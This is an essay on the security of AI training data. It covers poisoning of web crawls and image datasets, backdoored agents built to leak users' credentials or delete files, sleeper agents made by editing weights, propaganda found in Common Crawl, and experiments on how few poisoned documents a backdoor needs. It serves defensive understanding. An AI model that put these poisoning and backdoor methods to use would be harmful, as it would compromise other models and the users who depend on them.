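# Securing the Supply of AI Training Data and Testing Whether Alignment Survives Bad Data

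## How outside data enters a language model and what can go wrong

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns this ability and most of its behavior from training data, which consists of trillions of words of web pages, books, computer code and conversation. The organization that trains the model wrote very little of this data. The *training data supply chain* is everyone and everything the data passes through before it reaches that organization: authors, websites, the crawlers that copy them, dataset makers, vendors, annotators who mark answers, and other language models, which now write a good deal of the material.

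Because training data shapes a model's behaviour, whoever supplies it has some influence over the model, whether or not they want it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* in its well-known list of ten risks to language-model applications. The entry describes external data sources as especially risky because they may contain unverified or malicious content.

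### One model, stage by stage

Commercial developers describe their data only in outline. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text written by models). *Training Data Summary* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, names the web archive Common Crawl and datasets from the sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face. Numbers have to come from open projects. The Allen Institute for AI released the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, along with checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive points in training). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team assembled the data. Olmo 3 is small by commercial standards, and richer developers probably buy more human work, but its training stages follow the usual order.

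Training begins with *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Most of Olmo 3's corpus comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's collection of billions of web pages. The team started with 252.6 billion documents and used automatic rules to drop pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, or were not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each page for quality, which in practice meant how closely it resembled a few collections of explanations and chatbot conversations. The team repeated some of the best-scoring pages up to seven times. The final mix was 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 76% came from Common Crawl, about 14% from academic PDFs and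 about 7% from code on GitHub. These proportions are similar to the typical recipe in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which is 80% web crawl, 10% code, 5% books and papers and 5% curated text.

The mix contains 3.87 billion documents, too many for anyone to read. Even glancing at one every second, day and night, would take a person more than 120 years. People instead write rules for selecting documents. For the PDFs, human annotators helped decide which types of document to exclude because they contain personal information, such as bank statements. One language model then processed the first page of each PDF, and a smaller one processed its first 5,000 characters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the standard pipeline, reports that selection for safety and ethics also commonly relies on rules of thumb.

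Rules of this kind catch spam and junk, but they do not test whether a page is true or why its author published it. A fluent, well-organised page written in bad faith would presumably score well and might be included in the training data several times. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, argue more generally that data-cleaning methods are simple enough for attackers to get round, and that attackers can craft samples that automatic selection methods will prefer.

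Olmo 3 then goes through midtraining, a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens in which the outside data often comes from another model. Sources that the Olmo team labels synthetic make up about 58% of the mix. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages, and Google's Gemini supplied some of the worked reasoning.

*Post-training* covers the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model on example prompts paired with desired answers. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on about 2.27 million prompts, mostly from datasets that other groups had published. One of these, WildChat, contains real people's conversations with a chatbot. Two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated many of the answers. Ettinger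 and colleagues used automatic checks to remove code that failed its tests. They also filtered out answers that mentioned other developers' models, or whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". They evidently expected the other models' answers to teach Olmo habits and opinions as well as mathematics. Mixing this many sources is not unusual. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes two fine-tuning datasets drawn from 67 and 79 sources.

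Developers next use *preference data*, pairs of answers marked better and worse, to train a model towards the better kind. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team labelled each answer according to which model wrote it, without having a person compare the two. They took 200,000 prompts and had a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters write each "better" answer and one with 0.6 billion parameters write each "worse" one.

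The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The task takes place in an *environment*, such as a code repository or an imitation booking website where the model can take actions. Olmo 3's training used about 105,000 prompts at this stage, again largely from public datasets. Programs checked the mathematics, the code and whether responses followed instructions, while another language model graded open-ended conversation on a scale from 0 to 1.

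Commercial laboratories buy much of this material. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the trade for an article published by the research group Epoch AI. They found that suppliers include specialised start-ups, older data-labelling firms such as Mercor and Surge, software companies that build environments around their own products, and the laboratories' own staff. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. Some of the money goes to professionals, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters now advertise that rate for attorneys. People probably give an item at this stage far more attention than they give a web page, but they attend to the task and not to what the model does with it. A model may make 64 or 128 attempts at one task, and the grader is usually automatic.

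Faults can spread through this market in two ways. Laboratories reuse successful attempts as examples for midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, so a fault in an environment can affect earlier stages of the next model's training. Vendors also serve several customers, so the same fault can reach more than one laboratory. Barber and Denain report that exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared ones. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes figure of about $500 million a year for what the six largest Chinese laboratories spend with American data-labelling firms. Hu and colleagues point out that ordinary users also become suppliers when a developer updates a model on their prompts and feedback.

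### Poison, careless supply and bad generalisation

*Data poisoning* means deliberately placing or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose a prankster wants chatbots to recommend marmalade to anyone who asks about lighthouses. He poisons the training data by publishing a few hundred pages about lighthouses that also praise marmalade, for a crawler to collect. If this works, the model has a *backdoor*, which is planted behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. The condition is called the *trigger*. Here it is a mention of lighthouses, but in real attacks it is often a particular string of text. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears, so if a tester asks the model 200 questions about lighthouses and 150 of the answers recommend marmalade, the rate is 75%. A careful tester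 would also ask 200 questions about other things. If 150 of those answers recommend marmalade too, the model has been poisoned but has no backdoor, because the behaviour doesn't depend on the trigger.

The backdoor is the harder of the two outcomes to deal with because the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent. OWASP notes that this makes such changes hard to test for. If the trigger is a mention of lighthouses, a tester who never thinks to mention them could question the model for months without finding the backdoor.

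If a bug in a dataset maker's software pasted a marmalade advertisement into every page from a lighthouse society's website, the model might pick up exactly the same habit without any attacker. Careless or flawed supply of this sort seems to be common. *CM2* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, starts from 310,000 model-written dialogues in a public NVIDIA dataset and reports "substantial noise" in them. Simple rules cut the set to 280,000. OpenAI's GPT-5, which looked for deeper errors of meaning and reasoning, cut it to 30,000. How bad the 250,000 dialogues it rejected were depends on how strictly GPT-5 filtered, but a team that had trained on the whole set without checking would have trained mostly on those dialogues.

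Data from paid suppliers can also be flawed. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many website imitations are hastily generated and too buggy to be useful, and another interviewee worried about contractors who secretly let a language model do the work. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the data trade, states that Chinese model makers have blacklisted vendors over disorderly data and relays accounts of vendors getting experts to vouch for synthetic material. Human screening can miss many problems. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks that engineers had screened by hand, and a check of 138 of the tasks found real problems in 59.4%. The set is used for testing rather than training, but it combines tasks with an automatic grader, as a coding environment does. If the grader is wrong, reinforcement learning rewards the wrong thing. This was the main quality concern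 among Barber and Denain's interviewees, because a model that gets the reward through a trick, such as looking up the solution, learns the trick.

The third problem can arise without an attack or carelessness. A model can generalise badly from authentic documents that would pass inspection. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of AI in the training corpus is self-fulfilling, so that text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model more likely to behave badly itself. *Emergent misalignment* is a related effect in which training on data with a narrow flaw leads to broad bad behaviour. For instance, a model trained on code with undisclosed security holes may start giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code.

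The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Vetting suppliers may stop a dishonest one and should improve a careless one, but it doesn't help when the diaries are honest. Inspecting data catches visible faults, but an attacker can study the inspection and write data that passes it. The finished model may look the same in all three cases, so a developer who finds the marmalade habit still has to work out where it came from.

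### Why a dataset is not like a software library

Programmers also depend on strangers. Most software includes libraries that other people wrote, and attackers have slipped malicious code into some of them. Some of the defences against this also work for training data, but others depend on a reviewer being able to tell what code does by reading it. A programming language has fixed rules, so a patient reviewer can work out what a function will do, or run it in isolation and watch. Reviewers sometimes miss problems, even though those problems are present in the code they review.

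A document has no comparable effect of its own. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives as the standard objective:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{p_i(w)}$$

Here *w* stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and the *p* term is the probability that a model with those weights gives to token number *i*, given the tokens before it. *L* is large when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Training lowers *L* in many small steps. Each step is computed from a batch of text and the current weights, which reflect everything the model has trained on so far. A page about marmalade therefore changes the weights a good deal if the model gave its words low probabilities, and very little if it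 did not. Training on ten thousand ordinary pages about lighthouses may move the weights back, and post-training changes them again. The page's effect on the final model therefore can't be determined from the page alone.

Hu and colleagues cite attacks in which the trained model is safe and the backdoor appears only when someone compresses it to make it smaller. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, point to evidence that poisoning can also help an outsider work out whether a given record was in the training data. An inspector would be unlikely to foresee this leak from reading the poisoned text.

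Bad training data is also harder to fix than a bad software library. A programmer can replace the library with a corrected version, but deleting a bad document from a dataset doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. The dependable fix is to retrain the model without the document. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Developers can use provenance, a record of where data came from and what was done to it, to confirm that they received the file the supplier published, but not to predict how training on it will affect a model.

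### Two questions about robustness

*Alignment robustness* is how well a model's intended behaviour holds when its training data is flawed or hostile, when the model is trained further, and when it receives unusual inputs. People may test it to answer either of two questions, and the answers can differ.

One question is whether a particular model is compromised, which is mostly what a company wants to know before deploying it. An *alignment audit* addresses this by searching a single checkpoint for hidden or unintended behaviour. The answer holds only until the developer trains the model further.

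The other question is how easily someone could compromise this training process. A developer could test this by adding a known number of marmalade pages to the corpus of a trial run and measuring the attack success rate after training. The result depends on the filters, the data mix and the training recipe, so it holds for later models only as long as those stay roughly the same. If nobody attacked, a model can be clean even though its training process was easy to compromise.

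Securing the training data and testing the finished model also affect how useful the other is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers plant a backdoor in one of every ten models from a developer with weak defences, and that an audit misses half of all backdoors but never raises a false alarm. Of 100 such models, 10 have a backdoor and the audit catches 5. Of the 95 models that pass, 5 are compromised, or about 5%. If attackers succeed in only one of every hundred models at another developer, a model that passes the same audit has about a 0.5% chance of being compromised.

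## What outsiders can plant in training data, and what has been found there

People who study data poisoning disagree about how serious it is today. Some think that planting data is easy and has already begun, since anyone can publish a web page or upload a dataset and nobody reads most of what developers collect. Others point out that publishing a page isn't enough to change a model. A crawler has to find the page, the developer's filters have to keep it, and it has to make a difference among trillions of other words. The evidence for the first view comes mostly from experiments, while the evidence for the second comes mostly from examining real datasets and models.

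### Buying a piece of a web dataset

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could have altered popular datasets. The paper's prices and measurements come from 2022 and 2023, so they are now dated.

One attack, called split-view poisoning, exploits the way people share image datasets. Storing and republishing billions of pictures is expensive and raises privacy and copyright problems, so a dataset is often just a list of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the list's maker looked at them. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and whoever buys a lapsed domain decides which pictures later users receive from it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that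 less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, that is roughly 40,000 pictures. New datasets had the problem too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that someone could have bought for under $1,000.

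An old list is dangerous only if people still download from it, so the team bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. Attempts to make the model mislabel a chosen picture succeeded 60% of the time, and attempts to make a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded over 90% of the time.

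The other attack, frontrunning, targets Wikipedia. Volunteers remove most vandalism within minutes, but training sets use periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. If a bad edit is live when the snapshot process copies the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently. The process was so regular that Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. They calculated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English edition would get into a snapshot. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They made no edits and expected bans and limits on rapid editing to stop anyone from poisoning that much of Wikipedia. I worry more about an attacker who targets a dozen articles and tries again every month.

 

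The makers of six of the datasets responded by adding hashes, digital fingerprints that let a user detect a swapped picture. Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper still had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, and Carlini and colleagues sent them suggested fixes.

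These results apply only partly to language models. Common Crawl stores the text of the pages it visits, so a developer who trains on the stored copy doesn't face the lapsed-domain problem. But an attacker who wants text in Common Crawl can publish it on the web. Carlini and colleagues point out that a crawl has no trusted original to compare it against and no moderator to clean it up. Planting text in a crawl is therefore easier than planting images in a dataset built from a fixed list, although the attacker is less sure that any particular page will end up in a training set.

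### Three routes into an agent

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as clicking on a page or calling a software tool. Developers train agents on far less data than they use for pretraining, so a few hundred bad examples make up a much larger share. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of exploiting this with open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each backdoor was meant to make the agent send a user's private information to an outside server. They tested the agents in two standard settings, handling customer service through software tools and browsing websites.

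The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to supply poisoned examples for supervised fine-tuning. The customer-service agent trained on about 4,000 examples. Its backdoor never worked with 40 poisoned examples, but the attack success rate was about 1% with 80 and 97% with 100. A tester who stopped at 80 would badly underestimate the risk. The web agent trained on about 45,000 examples. Its backdoor first had an effect at 225 poisoned examples and reached a 99% success rate at 454.

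An attacker can also poison the environment in which a developer collects data. Developers often record a strong "teacher" model carrying out tasks, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. If the teacher obeys instructions to leak data that are hidden in a web page or tool, the leak becomes part of the training data, and the attacker has poisoned the dataset without having access to it. Boisvert and colleagues contaminated 5% of the customer-service recordings and 2.3% of the web recordings this way, and the models trained on them leaked data in 100% and about 92% of tests, respectively. However, the trigger in these tests was the hidden instruction itself, which the same models had already obeyed 17% and 41% of the time before training. The poisoning made an existing weakness much easier to exploit reliably, which is less surprising than planting a new one.

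The last route is to publish weights that already contain a backdoor and wait for a developer to build on them. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on thousands of clean examples, and the backdoor still worked in over 90% of customer-service tests and all web tests.

Four guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, each caught less than 8% of the directly poisoned examples, and one also flagged about half of the clean customer-service examples. A guardrail called AprielGuard did better on the web recordings from the poisoned environment, catching 69% with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues argue that enough poisoned examples would still remain for the attack to work. Their results support this for customer service, where the best guardrail would leave 158 poisoned examples and 100 are enough. The web case is less clear because the number remaining, fewer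 than 400, falls between 225, where the attack barely works, and 454, where it nearly always does.

In November 2026 Microsoft's security researchers raised similar concerns about coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints used in post-training can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. Three people who worked on that post also contributed to a detailed experiment described in *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). In its scenario, the attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process and publishes the resulting model for programmers to download. The experiment used two Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, that can run on ordinary hardware. The planted actions were deleting the user's files, leaking the user's commands and opening the machine to remote access.

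Syros and colleagues tested the backdoors in five public code repositories unlike the training tasks. When they added one poisoned example for every two clean ones, the attack succeeded in 84% to 95% of these tests, depending on the model and the planted action. With one for every four, it succeeded in 33% to 63%. They chose those two rates after trying a wider range with one of the three actions. In that trial, the attack never succeeded in the unfamiliar repositories when there was at most one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, although it sometimes did on tasks like those in training.

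That last result makes the low counts in *Malice in Agentland* look less alarming. A tenth of the roughly 2,400 clean examples is about 240, more than twice what the customer-service backdoor needed. The models and training methods differed, so the comparison is rough. But Boisvert and colleagues trained and tested their agents in the same kind of shop and on the same kind of websites, and an attacker usually can't count on that match. A dataset with as much poison as Syros and colleagues needed would also be hard to sell to anyone who read a sample. Someone who publishes only a checkpoint doesn't have to show the data, so the Syros experiment is stronger evidence against trusting downloaded models than against trusting purchased data.

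A compromised model could still look attractive to a buyer. Planting the backdoor lowered the smaller model's score on a test of command-line tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%, but a short round of reinforcement learning raised it to 35.6%. The attack success rate also rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model's overall scores stayed below the original's on both coding tests, so a buyer who compared scores would have had some reason to avoid it. Boisvert and colleagues had predicted, without testing it, that reinforcement learning would leave backdoors in place. These results fit that prediction, although the training lasted at most 22 steps and the attacker chose the tasks.

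An attacker who publishes weights may not need poisoned data, and even a perfect inspection of the training data would miss an attack made by editing the weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. It also reports that frontier agents can spot the edits. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, adds that Microsoft has not yet seen anyone use the technique in the wild.

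### An audit of Common Crawl

The experiments show what attackers could do if their data got in. Finding out what has got in requires searching real training data, and Common Crawl is a natural place to start because it is public and many developers use it. In April 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, published an audit of Common Crawl called *Pravda in the pipeline*. The lab searched the archive for pages from Russian and Chinese influence operations and then checked whether a model had memorised any of them.

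The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has been pretrained but not post-trained to be an assistant. They gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. Assistants are less useful for this test because post-training obscures what they memorised during pretraining.

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

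No one knows whether those pages have changed any model. Most of them appeared after December 2023, when Llama's training data ends, so the researchers could not test for them. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that they "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, which seems too confident. 40,000 pages are 0.002% of a single monthly crawl, which contains about 2 billion. Developers also discard most of what they download. The Olmo 3 team, for example, kept less than 4% of its documents. Mass-produced propaganda may well be discarded more often than the average page.

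Still, there are reasons to take the prediction seriously. DFRLab argues that propaganda has more influence when little else has been written on a subject, which is more likely in languages with less training data. It also cites the finding that 250 documents can be enough to compromise a model. But that experiment concerned a planted response to a trigger, whereas an article about Ukraine competes with everything else written about Ukraine.

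The audit's clearest evidence that propaganda reaches a model comes from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. In January 2023 RT published an article promoting a false story about American and Ukrainian biological laboratories. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. When the researchers supplied the opening, Llama reproduced the article almost word for word, so Meta's filters evidently did not keep it out. The audit did not test whether Llama repeats the article's claims when answering questions, which doesn't necessarily follow from being able to recite it. RT also publishes openly for human readers, so the article could have reached Llama without anyone trying to poison a model.

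Results for Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, were different. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites, Reliable Russian News, during 2023, but the researchers could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. DFRLab takes this as a sign that being in the archive is not enough to get into a model. That is probably true, but the test is weak evidence. Models mostly reproduce text they have seen many times, so Llama could have trained on each page once and still been unable to reproduce it.

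Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that spreads state media under other names, failed because its pages load their text with JavaScript, a programming language that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved empty pages. The exceptions were paid press releases, which the sites publish as ordinary text. Llama could reproduce almost all of one about an Iraq War documentary from China's state broadcaster CGTN, and recalled phone numbers and addresses from others. The CGTN release also appeared on PR Newswire, a large press-release service, so Llama may have learned it there.

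DFRLab cautions that a page in Common Crawl may never reach a given model, because developers such as Meta filter the data first. It also notes that Llama 3.1 is about two generations old and that nobody can fully reconstruct a training set by asking a model to complete articles. It concludes that the success of poisoning varies "greatly and often by chance", and that the risk is greatest for smaller developers and makers of open-weight models, who rely more on public crawls and tend to filter them less. Its claim that training data "has already been compromised" is correct if it means that the data contains propaganda. The audit does not show that the propaganda has changed what any assistant tells its users.

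### Activists and the difference between search and training

Some people poison data as a protest and announce it publicly. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, tries to make AI models malfunction by feeding them bad data. Its members reportedly work for major American AI companies, according to Futurism. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* explains that the project asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to corrupted material, and was inspired by research on how little poison an attack needs. By August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing movement.

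The activists' best-known success involved an AI search summary rather than training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and describes how DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once repeated the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages the system has just looked up, so it can repeat a false page even if no model has trained on it.

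The same confusion affects other reports. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page of invented claims about tech reporters' skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the claims less than 24 hours later. Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search, since training and evaluating one Olmo 3 model took about 56 days. The difference matters because a company can block a bad site from its search results at once but can't easily remove the site's influence from a trained model.

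None of these reports shows that activists have damaged a trained model. The activists may also have picked an unusually difficult goal. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a lot of random noise in their training data, but a tiny amount of carefully chosen data can cause a specific mistake. Making a model worse at everything probably takes far more poisoned data than planting one backdoor. Publicity makes it even harder, because developers can look up the project and block its pages. A group that worked more quietly and had a narrower aim would be more worrying.

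### What the lack of known cases is worth

The first view is right that outsiders can get material into training data cheaply, and the experiments with agents show that a modest number of examples can do serious damage once they reach a small fine-tuning set. The sceptics are right that most planted web pages are unlikely to work, and that nobody has shown one changing the behaviour of a widely used assistant. The two views mostly concern different stages of training, so they conflict less than they seem to. The public can search Common Crawl, but not the datasets that companies buy or commission for post-training, where the experiments suggest that poison works best.

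The lack of known attacks is more reassuring if an attack would leave traces. Buying lapsed domains does, because both the ownership records and the images change. Carlini and colleagues looked for this pattern in two datasets. In one, they found a single match, a domain reseller showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found none, but they examined only a few thousand of the more than 4 million domains with at least one changed image. This is decent evidence that nobody had used the attack widely by August 2022.

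Backdoors leave much less evidence, because they stay dormant until the trigger appears. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on a research programme that the American intelligence agencies ran to detect backdoors. They write that no single organisation can realistically vet all the outside data and models it uses. They also found that models develop similar weaknesses by accident, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass, so an investigator who discovers a strange trigger may be unable to tell whether anyone planted it. Banerjee, who writes about attacks on the integrity of AI systems, adds that victims are reluctant to publicise a compromise and attackers have no reason to. By contrast, he thinks a consistent political slant would be relatively easy to detect, because it shows up across the model's answers.

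A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that a model contains something planted, and let *d* be the probability that the public would have heard about it if it did. Assuming no false reports, the probability after hearing nothing is

$$P(\text{planted} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20%. If people would notice and report a political slant 80% of the time, hearing of none lowers the probability to about 5%. For a backdoor that would come to light only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 18%, so someone who was concerned about backdoors should be almost as concerned after years without a confirmed case. But a lack of reports never raises the probability, so anyone who thinks such attacks are already common needs other evidence.

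## How much poisoned data is needed, and whether larger models are safer

Training on more data makes a model harder to poison if an attack's success depends on the *share* of the data that is poisoned. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed share would have to plant more with every generation of models, and eventually an impossible amount. But if success depends on the *number* of poisoned examples, the extra clean data gives no protection. Collecting more data may even help the attacker, because drawing on more sources creates more places to plant poisoned examples.

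Earlier pretraining experiments mostly assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. A large study challenged that assumption in October 2025, and researchers have since been studying how widely its result applies.

### Seventy-two poisoned models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed computing budget, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The team placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each training set. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, to separate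 the effect of more data from the effect of a larger model. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a pretrained model, whereas many other backdoors only show up after post-training.

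Their measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the training loss *L* defined earlier:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent text has a low perplexity and random tokens have a very high one. The team had each model continue 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the two sets. They judged that an increase in perplexity of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

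With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The attack worked on the 13-billion-parameter model even though that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one.

The widely cited figure of 250 poisoned documents is the smallest number that worked among the three tested. Charts in Anthropic's summary of the study show the backdoor appearing during training as a rise in perplexity. The rise began after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, and after roughly 150 to 250 in the 600-million-parameter model. The number needed for this behaviour is therefore probably somewhat below 250, and it seems to have been highest for the smallest model.

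The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. For the largest model that is a share of

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

An attacker who needed 0.1% of the same data would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. A fairer comparison starts from the smallest model, where 250 documents were 0.0035% of the data. If the attack had required that share at every model size, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

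These counts refer to documents that reach training, and Souly and colleagues added theirs directly to the training data. A real attacker's pages would first have to get through the developer's filters, which are good at removing gibberish. If poisoned pages survived at a rate of 4%, roughly what the Olmo 3 team's early filtering kept, the attacker would have to publish about 6,250 pages to get 250 into the corpus, which is still easy for anyone who can write a script. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting any chosen page into a training set, rather than producing enough documents, because an attacker who could guarantee one page could simply make it longer.

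### Other behaviours and later stages

Besides the gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues tested one that switches the output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its published halfway checkpoint, mixing in poisoned data at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success was similar across these rates once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. In a related test, a poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on standard benchmarks, so ordinary capability tests would have missed the backdoor.

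The count rule did not hold perfectly. When batches contained many poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total. Training changes the weights once per batch, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a certain number of these updates must include some poison. In their most extreme test, which fits this idea, four batches made entirely of poisoned text produced a strong backdoor, whether Pythia had already trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000. But each batch held 1,024 examples, so this took about 4,100 poisoned examples. An attacker whose pages are scattered through a huge corpus doesn't need these extra examples, because nearly every poisoned page falls in a different batch.

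The team found a similar result in supervised fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German backdoor passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

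Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the Llama results:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here *ASR* is the attack success rate, *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. As *β* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86%. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so clean data dilutes the poison extremely slowly. The team warns that small changes to the data or the method could produce a different formula, so extending this one to trillions of tokens would be unwise.

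The developer's settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the team lowered the learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the weights) by a factor of 16 for GPT-3.5, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90.

Clean training after the last poisoned example also weakened the backdoors. Pythia's faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. Backdoors that all started with success rates near 100% faded at different speeds depending on how the team had mixed in the poison. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate almost to zero. The team also trained directly against the behaviour, using German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the GPT-3.5 backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly removed Pythia's backdoor. A real defender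 would have to know the planted behaviour before trying this.

### Harder behaviours take more examples

Anthropic describes the backdoors in the pretraining experiments as simple and low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether more complex behaviour follows the same pattern. In fine-tuning, more complex behaviour does seem to follow it, but with a higher number of poisoned examples.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, ran the most thorough replication. They tried to make an agent upload the user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year, while doing its normal work and not mentioning the upload. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted a run as successful if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison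 made up nearly half the data. From about 1,000, success became common, even though 1,000 examples made up only 24% of the data when combined with the largest clean set. The share of poisoned data therefore can't explain the results, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test of dilution than the earlier ones.

Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical. A researcher who trains only one model per setting could easily misjudge where the threshold is.

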